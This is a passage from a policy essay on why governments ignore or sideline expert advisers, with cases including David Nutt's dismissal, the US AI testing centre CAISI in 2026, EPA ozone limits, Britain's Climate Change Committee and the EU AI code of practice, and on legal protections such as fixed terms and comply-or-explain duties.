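A safety adviser can't set policy, so she cares about the chance that the government will use her advice. Suppose she values a better policy at 8 and what she gives up to acquire her expertise, including a higher salary, at 5. If p is the chance that the government uses her advice, her expected gain is 8p − 5, which is positive only if p is above 62.5%. At 80% she expects to gain 1.4, and at 50% she expects to lose 1.

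Ignoring her doesn't hurt the government straight away. She can't recover the 5 she has already put in, so even at 50% she may stay for an expected gain of 4 rather than leave with nothing. But AI changes quickly, and her skills soon go out of date. If keeping up takes another 5, an expected gain of 4 is no longer enough, and she will leave or stop learning. By then the minister who ignored her may have moved on, leaving his successor with an office where nobody understands the latest models.

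The departures also change who is left. An expert who values the policy at 20 stays until the chance falls below 25%, while a slacker who values it at 0 stays for the salary. A minister who ignores his advisers for long enough could end up with only the most committed and the least interested, which would give him better reasons to distrust the office than he had at the start.

An expert may stay in government even when ministers ignore most of her advice, provided she can publish it. Suppose the government uses her advice 40% of the time, and in half of the remaining cases a developer or another government acts on her published report. Her chance of making a difference is then 70% (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), which is enough for her to stay. If the government stops her publishing, the chance falls to 40% and she has reason to leave.

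### Leaving or speaking up

An unhappy expert can also complain before she leaves. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice", and argued that loyalty makes people try voice for longer. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it might really leave. But the people who care most about quality, and would complain most effectively, are often the first to leave.

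Complaining also has a downside for the expert. If a row with the minister would lower the expert's payoff by 1, on top of the 5 she spends on her skill, it is worthwhile only if it would raise the chance that he uses her advice above 6/8, or 75%. An expert who expects a lower chance will probably leave without complaining, and the minister will learn nothing from her departure.

Hirschman was struck by how few senior American officials had resigned in protest over the Vietnam War. He drew on the account of James Thomson, a former official, who described how the government had tamed its doubters by giving them a recognised role as dissenters. The doubters felt they had done their duty, and their colleagues could discount objections they had heard many times before. An adviser whom ministers repeatedly overrule can end up in the same position, even if nobody decided to sideline her.

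Evidence from the US federal government supports some of this. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (2021), by Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, used the personnel records of millions of employees from 1988 to 2011. It found that senior career officials left at higher rates after presidential elections, particularly from agencies whose outlook differed from the new president's. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), by Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, covered 1997 to 2019 and found no such cycle in the career civil service as a whole. Both findings can be true, because senior officials have more influence to lose than most career staff.

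Officials who stay in post may still put in less effort under a president from the other political side. Consistent with this, Spenkuch and colleagues also found that cost overruns on government contracts were about 8% larger than average when the official overseeing the contract and the president were on opposite sides. But contracting officers aren't scientific advisers, and neither study measured whether ministers or presidents had ignored anyone's advice.

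A closer case is the Economic Research Service, a body of economists in the US Department of Agriculture. In 2019 the department moved most of its posts from Washington to Kansas City. Officials said that this would save money and bring researchers closer to farmers, while some staff believed that it was punishment for unwelcome findings. Most of those who had to move left instead. Congress's auditors later found that staffing had largely recovered after about two years, but mainly through new recruits with less experience. Expertise can therefore take longer to replace than staff numbers. The departures don't prove that the economists felt ignored, since many people would refuse to move a thousand miles for any employer.

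### A dismissal that had little to do with firms

David Nutt, a British psychopharmacologist, chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which ministers must consult before they change a drug's legal class. In 2008 the council recommended leaving cannabis in the lowest class, and the government moved it up. Early in 2009 the government also rejected the council's recommendation to move ecstasy down from the highest class. Ministers kept Nutt as chair after both disagreements.

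In a lecture that a research centre published in October 2009, Nutt argued that alcohol and tobacco were more harmful than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy, and criticised the decision on cannabis. Alan Johnson, the Home Secretary, made him resign at the end of that month. Johnson argued that nobody could be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy. Nutt's supporters replied that he had only described the evidence. Five other members of the council resigned within two weeks, and Nutt later founded an independent committee that published its own assessments of drugs. The dismissal brought his views to far more people than the lecture had.

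Hardly any firm would have lost money if ministers had followed Nutt's advice. No legal company in Britain sold the drugs that the council wanted in lower legal classes. Alcohol producers may have disliked his comparison of alcohol with illegal drugs, but the advice that ministers rejected placed no restrictions on them. Ministers more likely dismissed him because they feared looking soft on drugs and were annoyed that he contradicted the government in public. A study that counted every dismissal as a sign of industry pressure would therefore misclassify this one.

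The British government was entitled to keep a strict law on cannabis for reasons that Nutt didn't share, such as the message a weaker law might send. But that doesn't settle whether it should have removed him for saying how harmful he thought the drug was.

### An American institute with three names

The most eventful AI case is CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre. The Commerce Department created it in November 2023, on President Biden's instructions, as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement agency.

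The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying at the time that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The institute had never had the power to limit anyone, because developers worked with it voluntarily, but its purpose did change. The Commerce Department says CAISI's tasks include protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The office that assesses the dangers of American models therefore also has to argue against some foreign rules for them.

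The next name change meant less. Trump began calling AI "super intelligence" in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. That autumn CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes much the same work as before, with "SI" in place of "AI".

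### The director who lasted four days

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI, but soon dropped him. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts his tenure at four days. The White House had him removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk.

The Commerce Department gave a different account. According to Mitchell, Burns was still completing the paperwork to join when the department picked Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said it had decided to go in another direction. The two accounts differ on whether Burns had started the job and who made the decision. In its account, the department also didn't explain why it changed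 its mind about someone it had just selected.

Anthropic was then in a bitter dispute with the administration. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* explains that the company had refused to loosen safeguards restricting the use of its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, and that the Pentagon effectively blacklisted it in February. If the Post's account is right, Burns lost his job because of his former employer rather than any advice he had given.

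### Reports withheld and decisions made elsewhere

On 5 May CAISI announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would submit new models for testing before release. The details disappeared from its website later that month without public explanation, according to Quartz (2026). Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story from June, attributes the removal to instructions from the White House. It also reports that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out an executive order on AI security. Both claims come from unnamed people familiar with the matter.

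The halt was partial. On 17 July NIST released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (NIST, 2026). Later that month CAISI and AISI published joint findings on another Chinese model in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). These reports may have become narrower, however. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained in August that CAISI no longer published results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although studying them was one of its tasks under the administration's own AI plan. By November, according to ABC News, the centre had stopped publishing its research.

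CAISI continued to test models privately, but its results seem to have had little influence. Transformer concludes that CAISI "has been sidelined" and reports that it was only marginally involved in two major decisions in the summer, when the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. CAISI had apparently tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles.

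Listening to the testers might even have saved a firm money. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, quotes Anthropic's claim that CAISI researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but if it described the researchers' view fairly, they were less worried than the officials who had imposed the controls, which lasted about two weeks.

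### A vacancy and an informal line to the White House

Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. The department gave no public reason, but an official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, had spent several weeks reviewing candidates. That may be true, though in its April statement to Mitchell the department called Fall "the next Director" and did not mention a short term. Khanna's letter refers to reports that the White House ousted both Fall and Burns, but Axios described Fall's departure as a resignation.

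Raman became acting director, and the department said it expected to name a permanent one within weeks. On 8 November, nearly 16 weeks later, the Associated Press reported that the department still hadn't done so. Two former officials also told the news agency anonymously that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the centre might alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. Others hoped that working closer to the president would bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

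The centre was short of money in any case. Transformer puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, made up of its usual $10 million from Congress and part of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund that is spread over two years. Congress also provided $10 million in 2024, under Biden, so the figure isn't evidence that Trump cut the centre's funding. Some members of Congress were trying to strengthen the centre while another part of the government restricted what it could say. In June, a House committee was considering a bill that would raise its funding to $20 million, and two representatives had drafted another that would authorise $100 million.

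Sidelining CAISI avoided publicity only until the Journal reported the halt in publication, a week after Trump signed the June order. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross that month asking him to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", and Khanna followed with a letter in August. Still, two letters from Congress are a milder reaction than the resignations that followed Nutt's dismissal.

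### What explains CAISI's treatment

The case includes a removal, a halt in reports and a resignation, which may have different causes. Five explanations are each plausible for at least one of these events.

| Event in 2026 | Costs to firms | Feud with Anthropic | Distrust of Biden-era staff | Ordinary turnover | Security officials taking over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns removed, April | Poor fit | Good fit | Poor fit | Poor fit | Poor fit |
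| Testing agreements taken offline, May | Possible | Poor fit | Poor fit | Poor fit | Good fit |
| Public reports halted, June | Possible | Poor fit | Possible | Poor fit | Good fit |
| Fall resigned, July | No evidence | No evidence | Poor fit | Good fit | Possible |

The feud explains Burns's removal best. Some officials told the Journal they saw a connection, which matches the Post's account. Burns had worked at OpenAI too, and nobody is reported to have objected to that. But the feud explains the later events poorly. The agreements that disappeared in May were with three of Anthropic's competitors, and an administration that wanted to hurt Anthropic had no need to suppress reports on every company's models. The government also didn't shun Anthropic entirely. Mitchell cites a report that the National Security Agency was using the company's Mythos Preview model in April.

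The feud also reversed the usual roles in disputes over safety, since the government wanted fewer restrictions and Anthropic refused to relax them. If Burns lost his job because of the dispute, the pressure on him came from a government angry with a cautious firm.

Distrust of the Biden administration's appointees may help explain why the institute was given a new name and purpose in 2025, when Lutnick attacked his predecessors' "censorship and regulations". It can't explain what happened to Burns, whom Trump's officials selected, or Fall, who had served in Trump's first administration. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, joined the institute under Biden, and Transformer still listed him as the institute's head of AI safety in July 2026.

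Ordinary turnover could explain Fall's departure, since people often leave government jobs after a few months and a temporary director is supposed to leave. But by Straight Arrow News' count, he was the third testing chief to go in about a year. An outsider can't tell whether the long vacancy afterwards was slow administration, which is common in Washington, or sidelining. It could be sidelining because an acting director who already runs all of NIST has little time to fight for one small office.

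The halt in publication fits best with a contest over who should judge AI models. The June order set up a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities and gave it to the Treasury and security agencies. According to the Journal, some officials were upset because they thought the process duplicated CAISI's work, and they saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain control. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Cairncross had also clashed with Bessent, although the Journal called the order a victory for both men. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that the whole administration was working closely together.

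Security officials also had a defensible reason for secrecy, because a detailed report on how well a model can break into computers might help someone do it. Budd accepted that the risks were serious and asked only that CAISI publish what it safely could. Security concerns would also explain why assessments of Chinese models continued for a while, since Washington wanted to warn businesses against those models. But publishing these assessments also cost American developers nothing, so they don't help distinguish security motives from commercial ones.

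OpenAI supported a stronger CAISI, and the Journal's sources said the company had also urged administration officials to preserve the centre's power. This is evidence against the simplest explanation based on firms' costs, that developers wanted a troublesome tester sidelined and the government agreed. A government trying mainly to protect developers' income would also have been unlikely to cut off Anthropic's foreign customers.

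Concern for firms' costs still played a subtler part in the argument. Analysts told the Journal that firms might worry about security officials judging a model risky and slowing its release. OpenAI may have defended CAISI partly because a familiar civilian tester that can't block anything is easier to deal with than the National Security Agency. David Sacks, an investor who advised the White House on AI, warned that too much testing could slow deployment, whoever ran it. But his objection applied equally to the security agencies, which gained influence as CAISI lost it.

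CAISI is also not known to have publicly recommended anything that would cost developers much, so officials had no such proposal to punish it for. Its treatment may still affect the advice it can give later. Under Gailmard and Patty's model, its best people would leave if they expected officials to ignore their findings and nobody else to read them. In July, a few weeks after the halt, Transformer still rated the centre's technical staff among the strongest in Washington. ABC News mentioned departures in November but didn't say how many people had left.

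## Legal protection for expert advice

In June 2026, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. No law prevented this, because none gave the centre a right to publish. Legislators have five main ways to protect an adviser: a fixed term in office, a right to publish, a comply-or-explain duty (which requires a government to follow expert advice or publish its reasons for not doing so), a power to demand information, and a budget that ministers cannot cut on their own.

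### What each protection does

If an adviser has a fixed term and ministers can remove her only for misconduct, she can tell them something unwelcome and keep her job. But they can ignore her until the term ends and then appoint someone more agreeable or leave the post empty. Britain's Climate Change Committee had no permanent chair for about two years after Lord Deben left in 2023.

A right to publish lets an adviser reach Parliament, journalists and other governments even if ministers refuse to meet her. It doesn't stop her from trimming her report to stay on good terms with ministers. For AI advice, the right would need security exceptions, which officials could abuse to hide embarrassing findings. A law could make the government justify each redaction, as New York's RAISE Act requires for redactions of firms' trade secrets.

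The comply-or-explain duty deals with quiet neglect, such as the railway regulator's decades of inaction on worn rails, by requiring the government to answer in public. But the government can still give a poor answer, and it may escape the duty by making no decision.

An adviser with the power to demand information doesn't have to depend on firms' goodwill, whereas AISI still does. But this power doesn't affect what ministers do with her findings, and a firm can still send her more documents than she can review, a tactic Wagner described.

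A protected budget is meant to stop a government from defunding an office it dare not close, but it did little for the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau once the president controlled the person who had to request the money. The bureau, a regulator rather than an adviser, gets its money from the central bank rather than through an annual vote in Congress. In February 2025 its acting director, whom Trump had chosen, declined to request the next instalment, and in July Congress cut the maximum the bureau could receive by almost half.

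### What the Supreme Court left of fixed terms

In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Commissioners served seven-year terms, and the law let a president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump cited none of these grounds. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that he didn't need to cite any of them.

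Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the president must be free to remove officials who use executive power, because the Constitution gives that power to the president alone and those officials act for him. The FTC writes binding rules, sues firms and judges cases against them, and the Court counts all three as executive power. The decision overturned a 1935 precedent. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions without cause.

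Justice Sonia Sotomayor called the decision "grievously wrong" in her dissent, according to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). She argued that no constitutional provision specifically addresses removal and that the ruling upset more than a century of practice. *A President Unbound*, a critical article in the *California Law Review*, notes that the Court warned in 1988 of the "coercive influence" of a power to dismiss commissioners at will. An official who fears dismissal may soften her views before anyone threatens her.

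On the same day, the Court let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, keep her post for now. The Congressional Research Service reads that ruling as upholding the governors' protection because of the central bank's unusual history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes a narrower ruling that the administration had failed to let Cook argue her case.

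Safety advisers make no binding rules, so the ruling threatens them less than it threatens regulators. The Supreme Court allowed for offices without executive power and said that Congress may create independent bodies to help with its own work. A panel that studied frontier models and reported to Congress could probably keep fixed terms. But the Court also said that an agency uses executive power whenever it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties". If Congress let the panel order developers to hand over models and fine those that refused, its members would probably lose their protection from dismissal.

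Congress could try giving the panel's members fixed terms while leaving the power over firms with an agency that the president controls. The president could then tell the agency to refuse the panel's requests. The National Transportation Safety Board, whose vice-chair Trump removed in 2025, is a harder case because it can demand evidence, though it otherwise only investigates and recommends. *Slaughter* doesn't settle whether the board's members can have secure terms, or whether a president may directly remove officials appointed by a department head. The second question could matter for the director of CAISI (renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026).

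Procedural duties look legally safer. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's general rules on how agencies must make decisions. For example, Congress can still require a commission to have a minimum number of members before it acts. A duty to explain why an agency departed from expert advice is also a procedural rule.

### Sixty to seventy parts per billion

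Such a duty has applied to American air pollution since 1977, and the limit on ozone is a favourable test of it. Ozone forms when other pollutants react in sunlight, and it can send people with asthma to hospital. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set a limit that protects public health with an adequate margin of safety, and the Supreme Court held in 2001 that EPA may not consider cost when setting it. States whose air exceeds the limit must reduce pollution, so a lower limit can be very expensive for power stations and factories.

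The act also created an independent committee of scientists, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC). EPA's head appoints its seven members, and larger panels of specialists help it with each pollutant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality Standards and Sound Science* (2008). EPA may depart from the committee's advice but must explain any important difference, and courts can reject the explanation.

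| Period | Committee's advice on the health limit, in parts per billion | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2008 | 60 to 70, unanimously | Lowered the limit from 84 to 75 |
| 2010–2011 | 60 to 70 again | Proposed 60 to 70, drafted a rule at 70, then withdrew it |
| 2014–2015 | 60 to 70, with a warning about 70 | Set 70 |
| 2020 | Most members of a changed committee: keep 70 | Kept 70 |
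| 2023 | Most members of another new committee: 55 to 60 | Began a new review |

EPA partly rejected the committee's advice when it chose 75 in 2008. The old limit was nominally 80, but the D.C. Circuit's *State of Mississippi v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013) explains that rounding made it 84 in practice. EPA would have had to lower the limit by 14 to reach the top of the committee's range, and it lowered it by 9, nearly two-thirds of the way. EPA might have made some of that cut without the committee, since it had new studies of its own to consider.

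The duty forced EPA to record its reasons, which had some substance. The main laboratory studies had each exposed 30 healthy volunteers to ozone at 80 and at 60, but at no levels in between. No more than six lost a tenth or more of their lung function at levels below 80. One of the committee's scientists had called the number of data points "pitiful". Larger population studies linked lower levels to illness, but EPA doubted that ozone alone was responsible. It said a limit below 75 would add significant protection only if those links were causal and the harm continued well below the levels tested in the key experiments, and it wasn't prepared to assume either.

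States and environmental groups sued, and the court set out two ways for EPA to justify departing from the committee's advice. If EPA disputed the committee's science, it needed a sound scientific reason. If it accepted the science, it could explain why it had struck a different balance, and judges would look only for arbitrary or irrational choices. Judges therefore have to decide which part of the advice is science, and Jasanoff thought experts and officials would always fight over that line. The committee had cited "overwhelming scientific evidence" for a limit no higher than 70, but EPA called the advice a mixture of science and policy. Legal Planet's *The Bush Ozone Standards and the D.C. Circuit* (2013) explains that the court wasn't sure which it was and let 75 stand. Legal Planet predicted that the committee would learn to write "in our scientific judgment".

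CASAC learned to separate its scientific advice from its policy advice. CASAC (2014) said that choosing a number within its recommended range was a policy judgement, but that on the scientific evidence 70 parts per billion left little margin of safety. EPA still chose 70 in its *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Ozone* (2015), and the same court upheld that number in 2019.

The duty did help EPA defend advice it had accepted. Mississippi and several industry groups sued in the same case because they thought a limit of 75 was too strict. The D.C. Circuit rejected their claim, partly because EPA could point to the committee's unanimous view that the old limit was too weak. The duty also had some effect in an earlier case about fine particles, when the court found in 2009 that EPA had not adequately explained why it rejected the committee's advice. EPA tightened the fine-particle limit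 in 2012, although a different president was in office by then.

An agency that loses in court may respond by explaining its decision better without changing it. The committee had also wanted a separate seasonal ozone limit to protect crops and forests. EPA agreed that a seasonal measure made the most biological sense but reused its health limit. In *EPA Proposes Science-Based Standards to Protect Public Health, Environment from Ozone "Smog"*, the Environmental Defense Fund blames this decision on President Bush's intervention. The court sent this part of the rule back in 2013. Oren concludes in *Agencies May Differ from their Expert Scientific Panels* that an agency may disagree with its scientists if it explains itself rationally. EPA reused the health limit again in 2015, lost in court again in 2019, and still had no seasonal limit at the end of 2020.

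### How two administrations got round the duty

President Obama's EPA reopened the 2008 decision. In January 2010 it proposed a limit between 60 and 70 in another rule titled *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Ozone*, and a draft final rule, EPA (2011), would have set it at 70. EPA had estimated that a limit of 70 would cost between $19 billion and $25 billion a year by 2020. Business groups lobbied the White House against the rule while unemployment was around 9%. On 2 September 2011 Obama asked EPA to withdraw it. He said he wanted to reduce burdens and uncertainty for business during the recovery, and that the limit was due for review in 2013 anyway.

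The law forbade EPA to consider cost when it set a limit, but in 2011 EPA withdrew its proposed limit and did not set a new one. The duty to explain applied only to proposed and final rules, not to abandoned ones. Several groups challenged the withdrawal, but the D.C. Circuit dismissed their petitions because EPA had taken no final action that a court could review. Obama could therefore act on cost even though EPA could not legally consider it, and the limit stayed at 75 for another four years.

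EPA eventually adopted the limit of 70 that it had withdrawn. By then it estimated the cost at $1.4 billion a year outside California, partly because other rules were already cutting pollution. The two estimates have different baselines, and the evidence of harm had also grown, so cost may not explain the whole change. But the government accepted 70 only after the estimated cost had gone from very high to fairly low, as the argument about concentrated costs predicts.

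A government can also change what the committee advises. EPA tried a mild form of this in December 2006, less than two months after the committee's ozone letter. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency involved political appointees in choosing studies and moved the committee's comments on the main policy paper to the public comment period. Officials said the changes would speed up reviews, which were regularly late. Obama's EPA reversed the main changes in 2009.

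The Trump administration went further in 2017, when EPA barred scientists who held its research grants from its advisory committees but still allowed scientists paid by industry to serve. EPA then reviewed the ozone limit without the usual specialist panel. Most of the remaining committee advised keeping the limit at 70 parts per billion, and EPA did so in December 2020. Because it followed that advice, it had no disagreement to explain. Courts had struck down the ban on grant-holders earlier that year, too late to affect the advice.

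President Biden's EPA dismissed the entire committee in 2021 and appointed a new one, saying this would restore its independence. When most of the new members recommended 55 to 60, EPA started a fresh review instead of deciding. Trump's second administration dismissed the entire committee again in January 2025. Any government that must explain its disagreements with a panel has a reason to choose a panel that agrees with it, so panel members also need protected terms.

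### Britain's Climate Change Committee

The UK's Climate Change Act 2008 set up an expert committee that recommends "carbon budgets", five-year caps on the country's greenhouse gas emissions. The government sets each budget about 12 years before it begins, and ministers must publish their reasons if they choose a different level from the one the committee recommended. The committee also reports to Parliament every year on progress, and the government must reply. Ministers across the UK still appoint the committee's members and pay for its work.

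Parliament approved each of the first six budgets, which run to 2037, at the level the committee advised. The advice probably made a difference to the fourth budget, because some ministers wanted a looser one in 2011. The government accepted the recommended level but promised to review it in 2014, and the review left it unchanged. In 2012 the committee advised including international flights and shipping, but the government did not do so until the sixth budget, in 2021.

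Policies to meet the budgets have lagged well behind. In its July 2024 progress report, the committee found credible plans for only a third of the emission cuts needed to reach Britain's 2030 target. Companies pay nothing when Parliament approves a cap that starts in 12 years, but the policies needed to meet it impose costs on identifiable firms. In 2015, for example, the government dropped a rule that would have made new homes carbon-neutral from 2016, saying it wanted to reduce regulation on housebuilders. Britain's record therefore looks excellent if one counts accepted budgets, but much poorer if one gives more weight to advice that costs firms money now.

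The UK High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that the government's plans for meeting its carbon budgets were unlawful, and ministers had to rewrite them. The court could require ministers to give proper reasons for a plan, but it could not require that the plan would work.

Published studies find that the committee has influenced debate more than delivery. Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2021), in "The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates", found that members of Parliament treated the committee as a trusted source and used its analysis to argue for more ambitious policy. The same researchers also interviewed experts about the act as a whole. Many said it had made the long-term direction clearer, but they were less confident that it guaranteed the policies needed to get there. Neither study can show what Britain would have emitted without the committee.

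### The EU's code for general-purpose AI

The EU put broad duties into law first and then asked experts for the details. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but does not specify exactly how. Those details are in a code of practice, which firms can sign voluntarily and use to show that they obey the act.

In September 2024 the European Commission chose 13 independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting. Nearly a thousand firms, researchers and campaign groups took part. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final code in July, more than two months late.

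The third draft was less demanding than the second. It dropped a set of performance indicators and moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks every signatory had to assess to a list of additional risks to consider. Corporate Europe Observatory and another campaign group, LobbyControl, complained that the largest developers got their own meetings with the drafters. Several politicians who had negotiated the act also protested. The final code still requires independent outside evaluation, but a developer can skip it if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. Developers send their full safety reports to the Commission and publish summaries only where that helps reduce the risks.

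Developers had lobbied for a lighter code, which probably explains some of these changes. But the experts also had to stay within the act, and they would have cut some vague or duplicated duties anyway. They still kept outside evaluation, with exceptions, whereas California dropped compulsory audits.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Meta must still show the Commission by other means that it complies with the act, whereas a developer that refuses to work with AISI has no such obligation.

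The act also lets its scientific panel, which can have up to 60 members, send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand documents or evaluate the model, but the act doesn't require it to do either. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine the developers of these models and order them to restrict or recall a model. So the panel's advice is backed by stronger powers than AISI's, as long as the Commission is willing to use them.

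### Duties written into law but not yet in force

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the EU to pause its AI rules for two years, including those for general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and the duties on those models began on time in August. The duties on "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants were due a year later. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them by 16 months, to December 2027. It also postponed the duties on high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices by 12 months, to August 2028.

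The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards weren't ready, and firms would have struggled to follow the rules without them. But when a duty depends on a standard, a delay in writing the standard also delays the duty. Companies and consultancies held more than half the seats on the committee responsible for the standards, though nobody has shown that they slowed its work.

Advice seems to be safest once firms are already living with it.

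| Stage of the measure | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Awaiting a decision | US ozone limit of 70, 2011 | Withdrawn for four years |
| Awaiting a decision | Yearly outside audits in California's SB 53 | Dropped |
| Awaiting a decision | Britain's promised AI safety law | No government bill |
| In law, not yet in force | EU duties on high-risk systems | Delayed by 12 to 16 months |
| In force | US ozone limit of 75 | Survived an industry lawsuit |
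| In force | EU duties on general-purpose models | Left out of the 2026 delay |

Law protects expert advice partly because the obstacles to passing a law also make it hard to repeal. An industry needs only a few allies to block a bill, but it needs a majority to repeal one that has passed. Firms that have already paid to comply may also want their rivals to keep paying. But the examples make this protection look stronger than it is, because advice that is popular or costs firms little is more likely to become law and would have met less resistance anyway.

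Protection also depends on the kind of law used. In 2023 Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

### Who holds the experts to account?

Roberts argues that voters can't judge a president for decisions made by officials he can't remove. This argument is persuasive for a commission that fines companies but much weaker for an adviser, since the minister still decides and can refuse the advice. A comply-or-explain duty even helps voters, because it lets them see what the experts recommended and why the minister chose otherwise.

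Protected advisers can gain power without winning an election. If refusing them means years in court, a minister may accept a recommendation she thinks too costly. The ozone committee's advice included a view on how much safety margin people should have, a question on which its members had no special authority. Experts can also be wrong or share a professional bias, and a long term keeps them in place after others have noticed. Protection from the president may also expose them to someone else's influence. In *Slaughter*, Roberts quoted an article Justice Elena Kagan wrote as a professor, which argued that Congress tends to gain more influence over agencies that are insulated from the president.

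Legislators can meet much of the objection without letting ministers replace a whole panel at once. They can allow removal for misconduct or incompetence, require members to disclose their interests, and keep the final decision with elected politicians. They can also stagger the terms. If nine members serve nine-year terms and one leaves every year, a president replaces four of them in a four-year term, one short of a majority. Such long terms would have a drawback on AI, because a specialist appointed in 2026 would still be advising on frontier models in 2035.

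## Coalitions that carry expert advice into policy

Legislators decide whether an adviser gets a fixed term or a right to publish, and they decide on most of the advice that would cost firms money. Advisers can't vote on these decisions or fund campaigns, and the rules of their job may forbid them to lobby, so they rarely get proposals adopted on their own. They need a reform coalition, meaning the officials, politicians, firms and outside groups whose joint support turns an expert proposal into policy.

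Politicians bring votes to the coalition, while firms and donors can pay for research and lobbying. Allies protect the expert, because a minister who dismisses her has to quarrel with them too. They also protect the minister, who can point to the employers and trade unions that asked for the rule if it turns out badly.

Research on these coalitions may make them look more powerful than they are. Peiffer (2012), in *'Reform' Coalitions*, reviewed studies of alliances between governments and business, mostly in developing countries. She found that researchers had mostly studied places where a coalition formed, and often credited the coalition with reforms without showing that it caused them.

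### Three accounts of when experts win

The economist John Williamson commissioned 13 case studies of economic reform in countries including Australia, Chile and Poland for *The Political Economy of Policy Reform* (1994). He and the political scientist Stephan Haggard concluded that no single condition guaranteed success, but that a united team of economists needed a determined leader and a solid political base. People who had played leading parts in the reforms wrote the case studies, so they had reason to think well of economists.

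*Conditionality and the Political Economy of Policy Reform in Latin America* (1997), from the British research institute ODI, gives the economists less credit. In five of the six countries it covers, economic policy changed course when a new leader took over. Economists designed the reforms but had little power to start them. In Ecuador between 1984 and 1986, a committed team made little progress even though President León Febres Cordero agreed that policy had to change. He feared losing support in the highlands if he freed trade in food crops, and his opponents controlled Congress.

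Haas's *Introduction* (1992) to a journal issue on expertise in world politics argued that experts matter most when leaders are uncertain. A minister who knows that a rule would lose her the next election can weigh that against the advice. If she can't tell who would gain or lose from a new technology, she has to ask someone, though it often takes a crisis for her to realise this. Haas called the experts she turns to an "epistemic community", whose members share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. He expected them to withdraw from the debate if new evidence refuted their beliefs about causes, whereas a lobby would carry on.

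Haas accepted that earlier studies had found that scientists had slight and short-lived influence on American policy, and that politics tends to decide an issue when experts disagree. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that most research on epistemic communities still focused narrowly on scientists.

Eduardo Dargent, a Peruvian political scientist, asked how some experts outlast the leaders who appointed them. In his dissertation, *Technocracy under democracy*, he compared economic and health officials in Colombia and Peru over several decades and found that the economists were generally better at keeping their independence. He gave four reasons why experts last:

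- The subject is too technical for politicians to argue with them.
- The experts agree with one another, so replacing them would not change the advice.
- Bad results cost the government dearly.
- Several powerful interests watch the policy, and none dominates.

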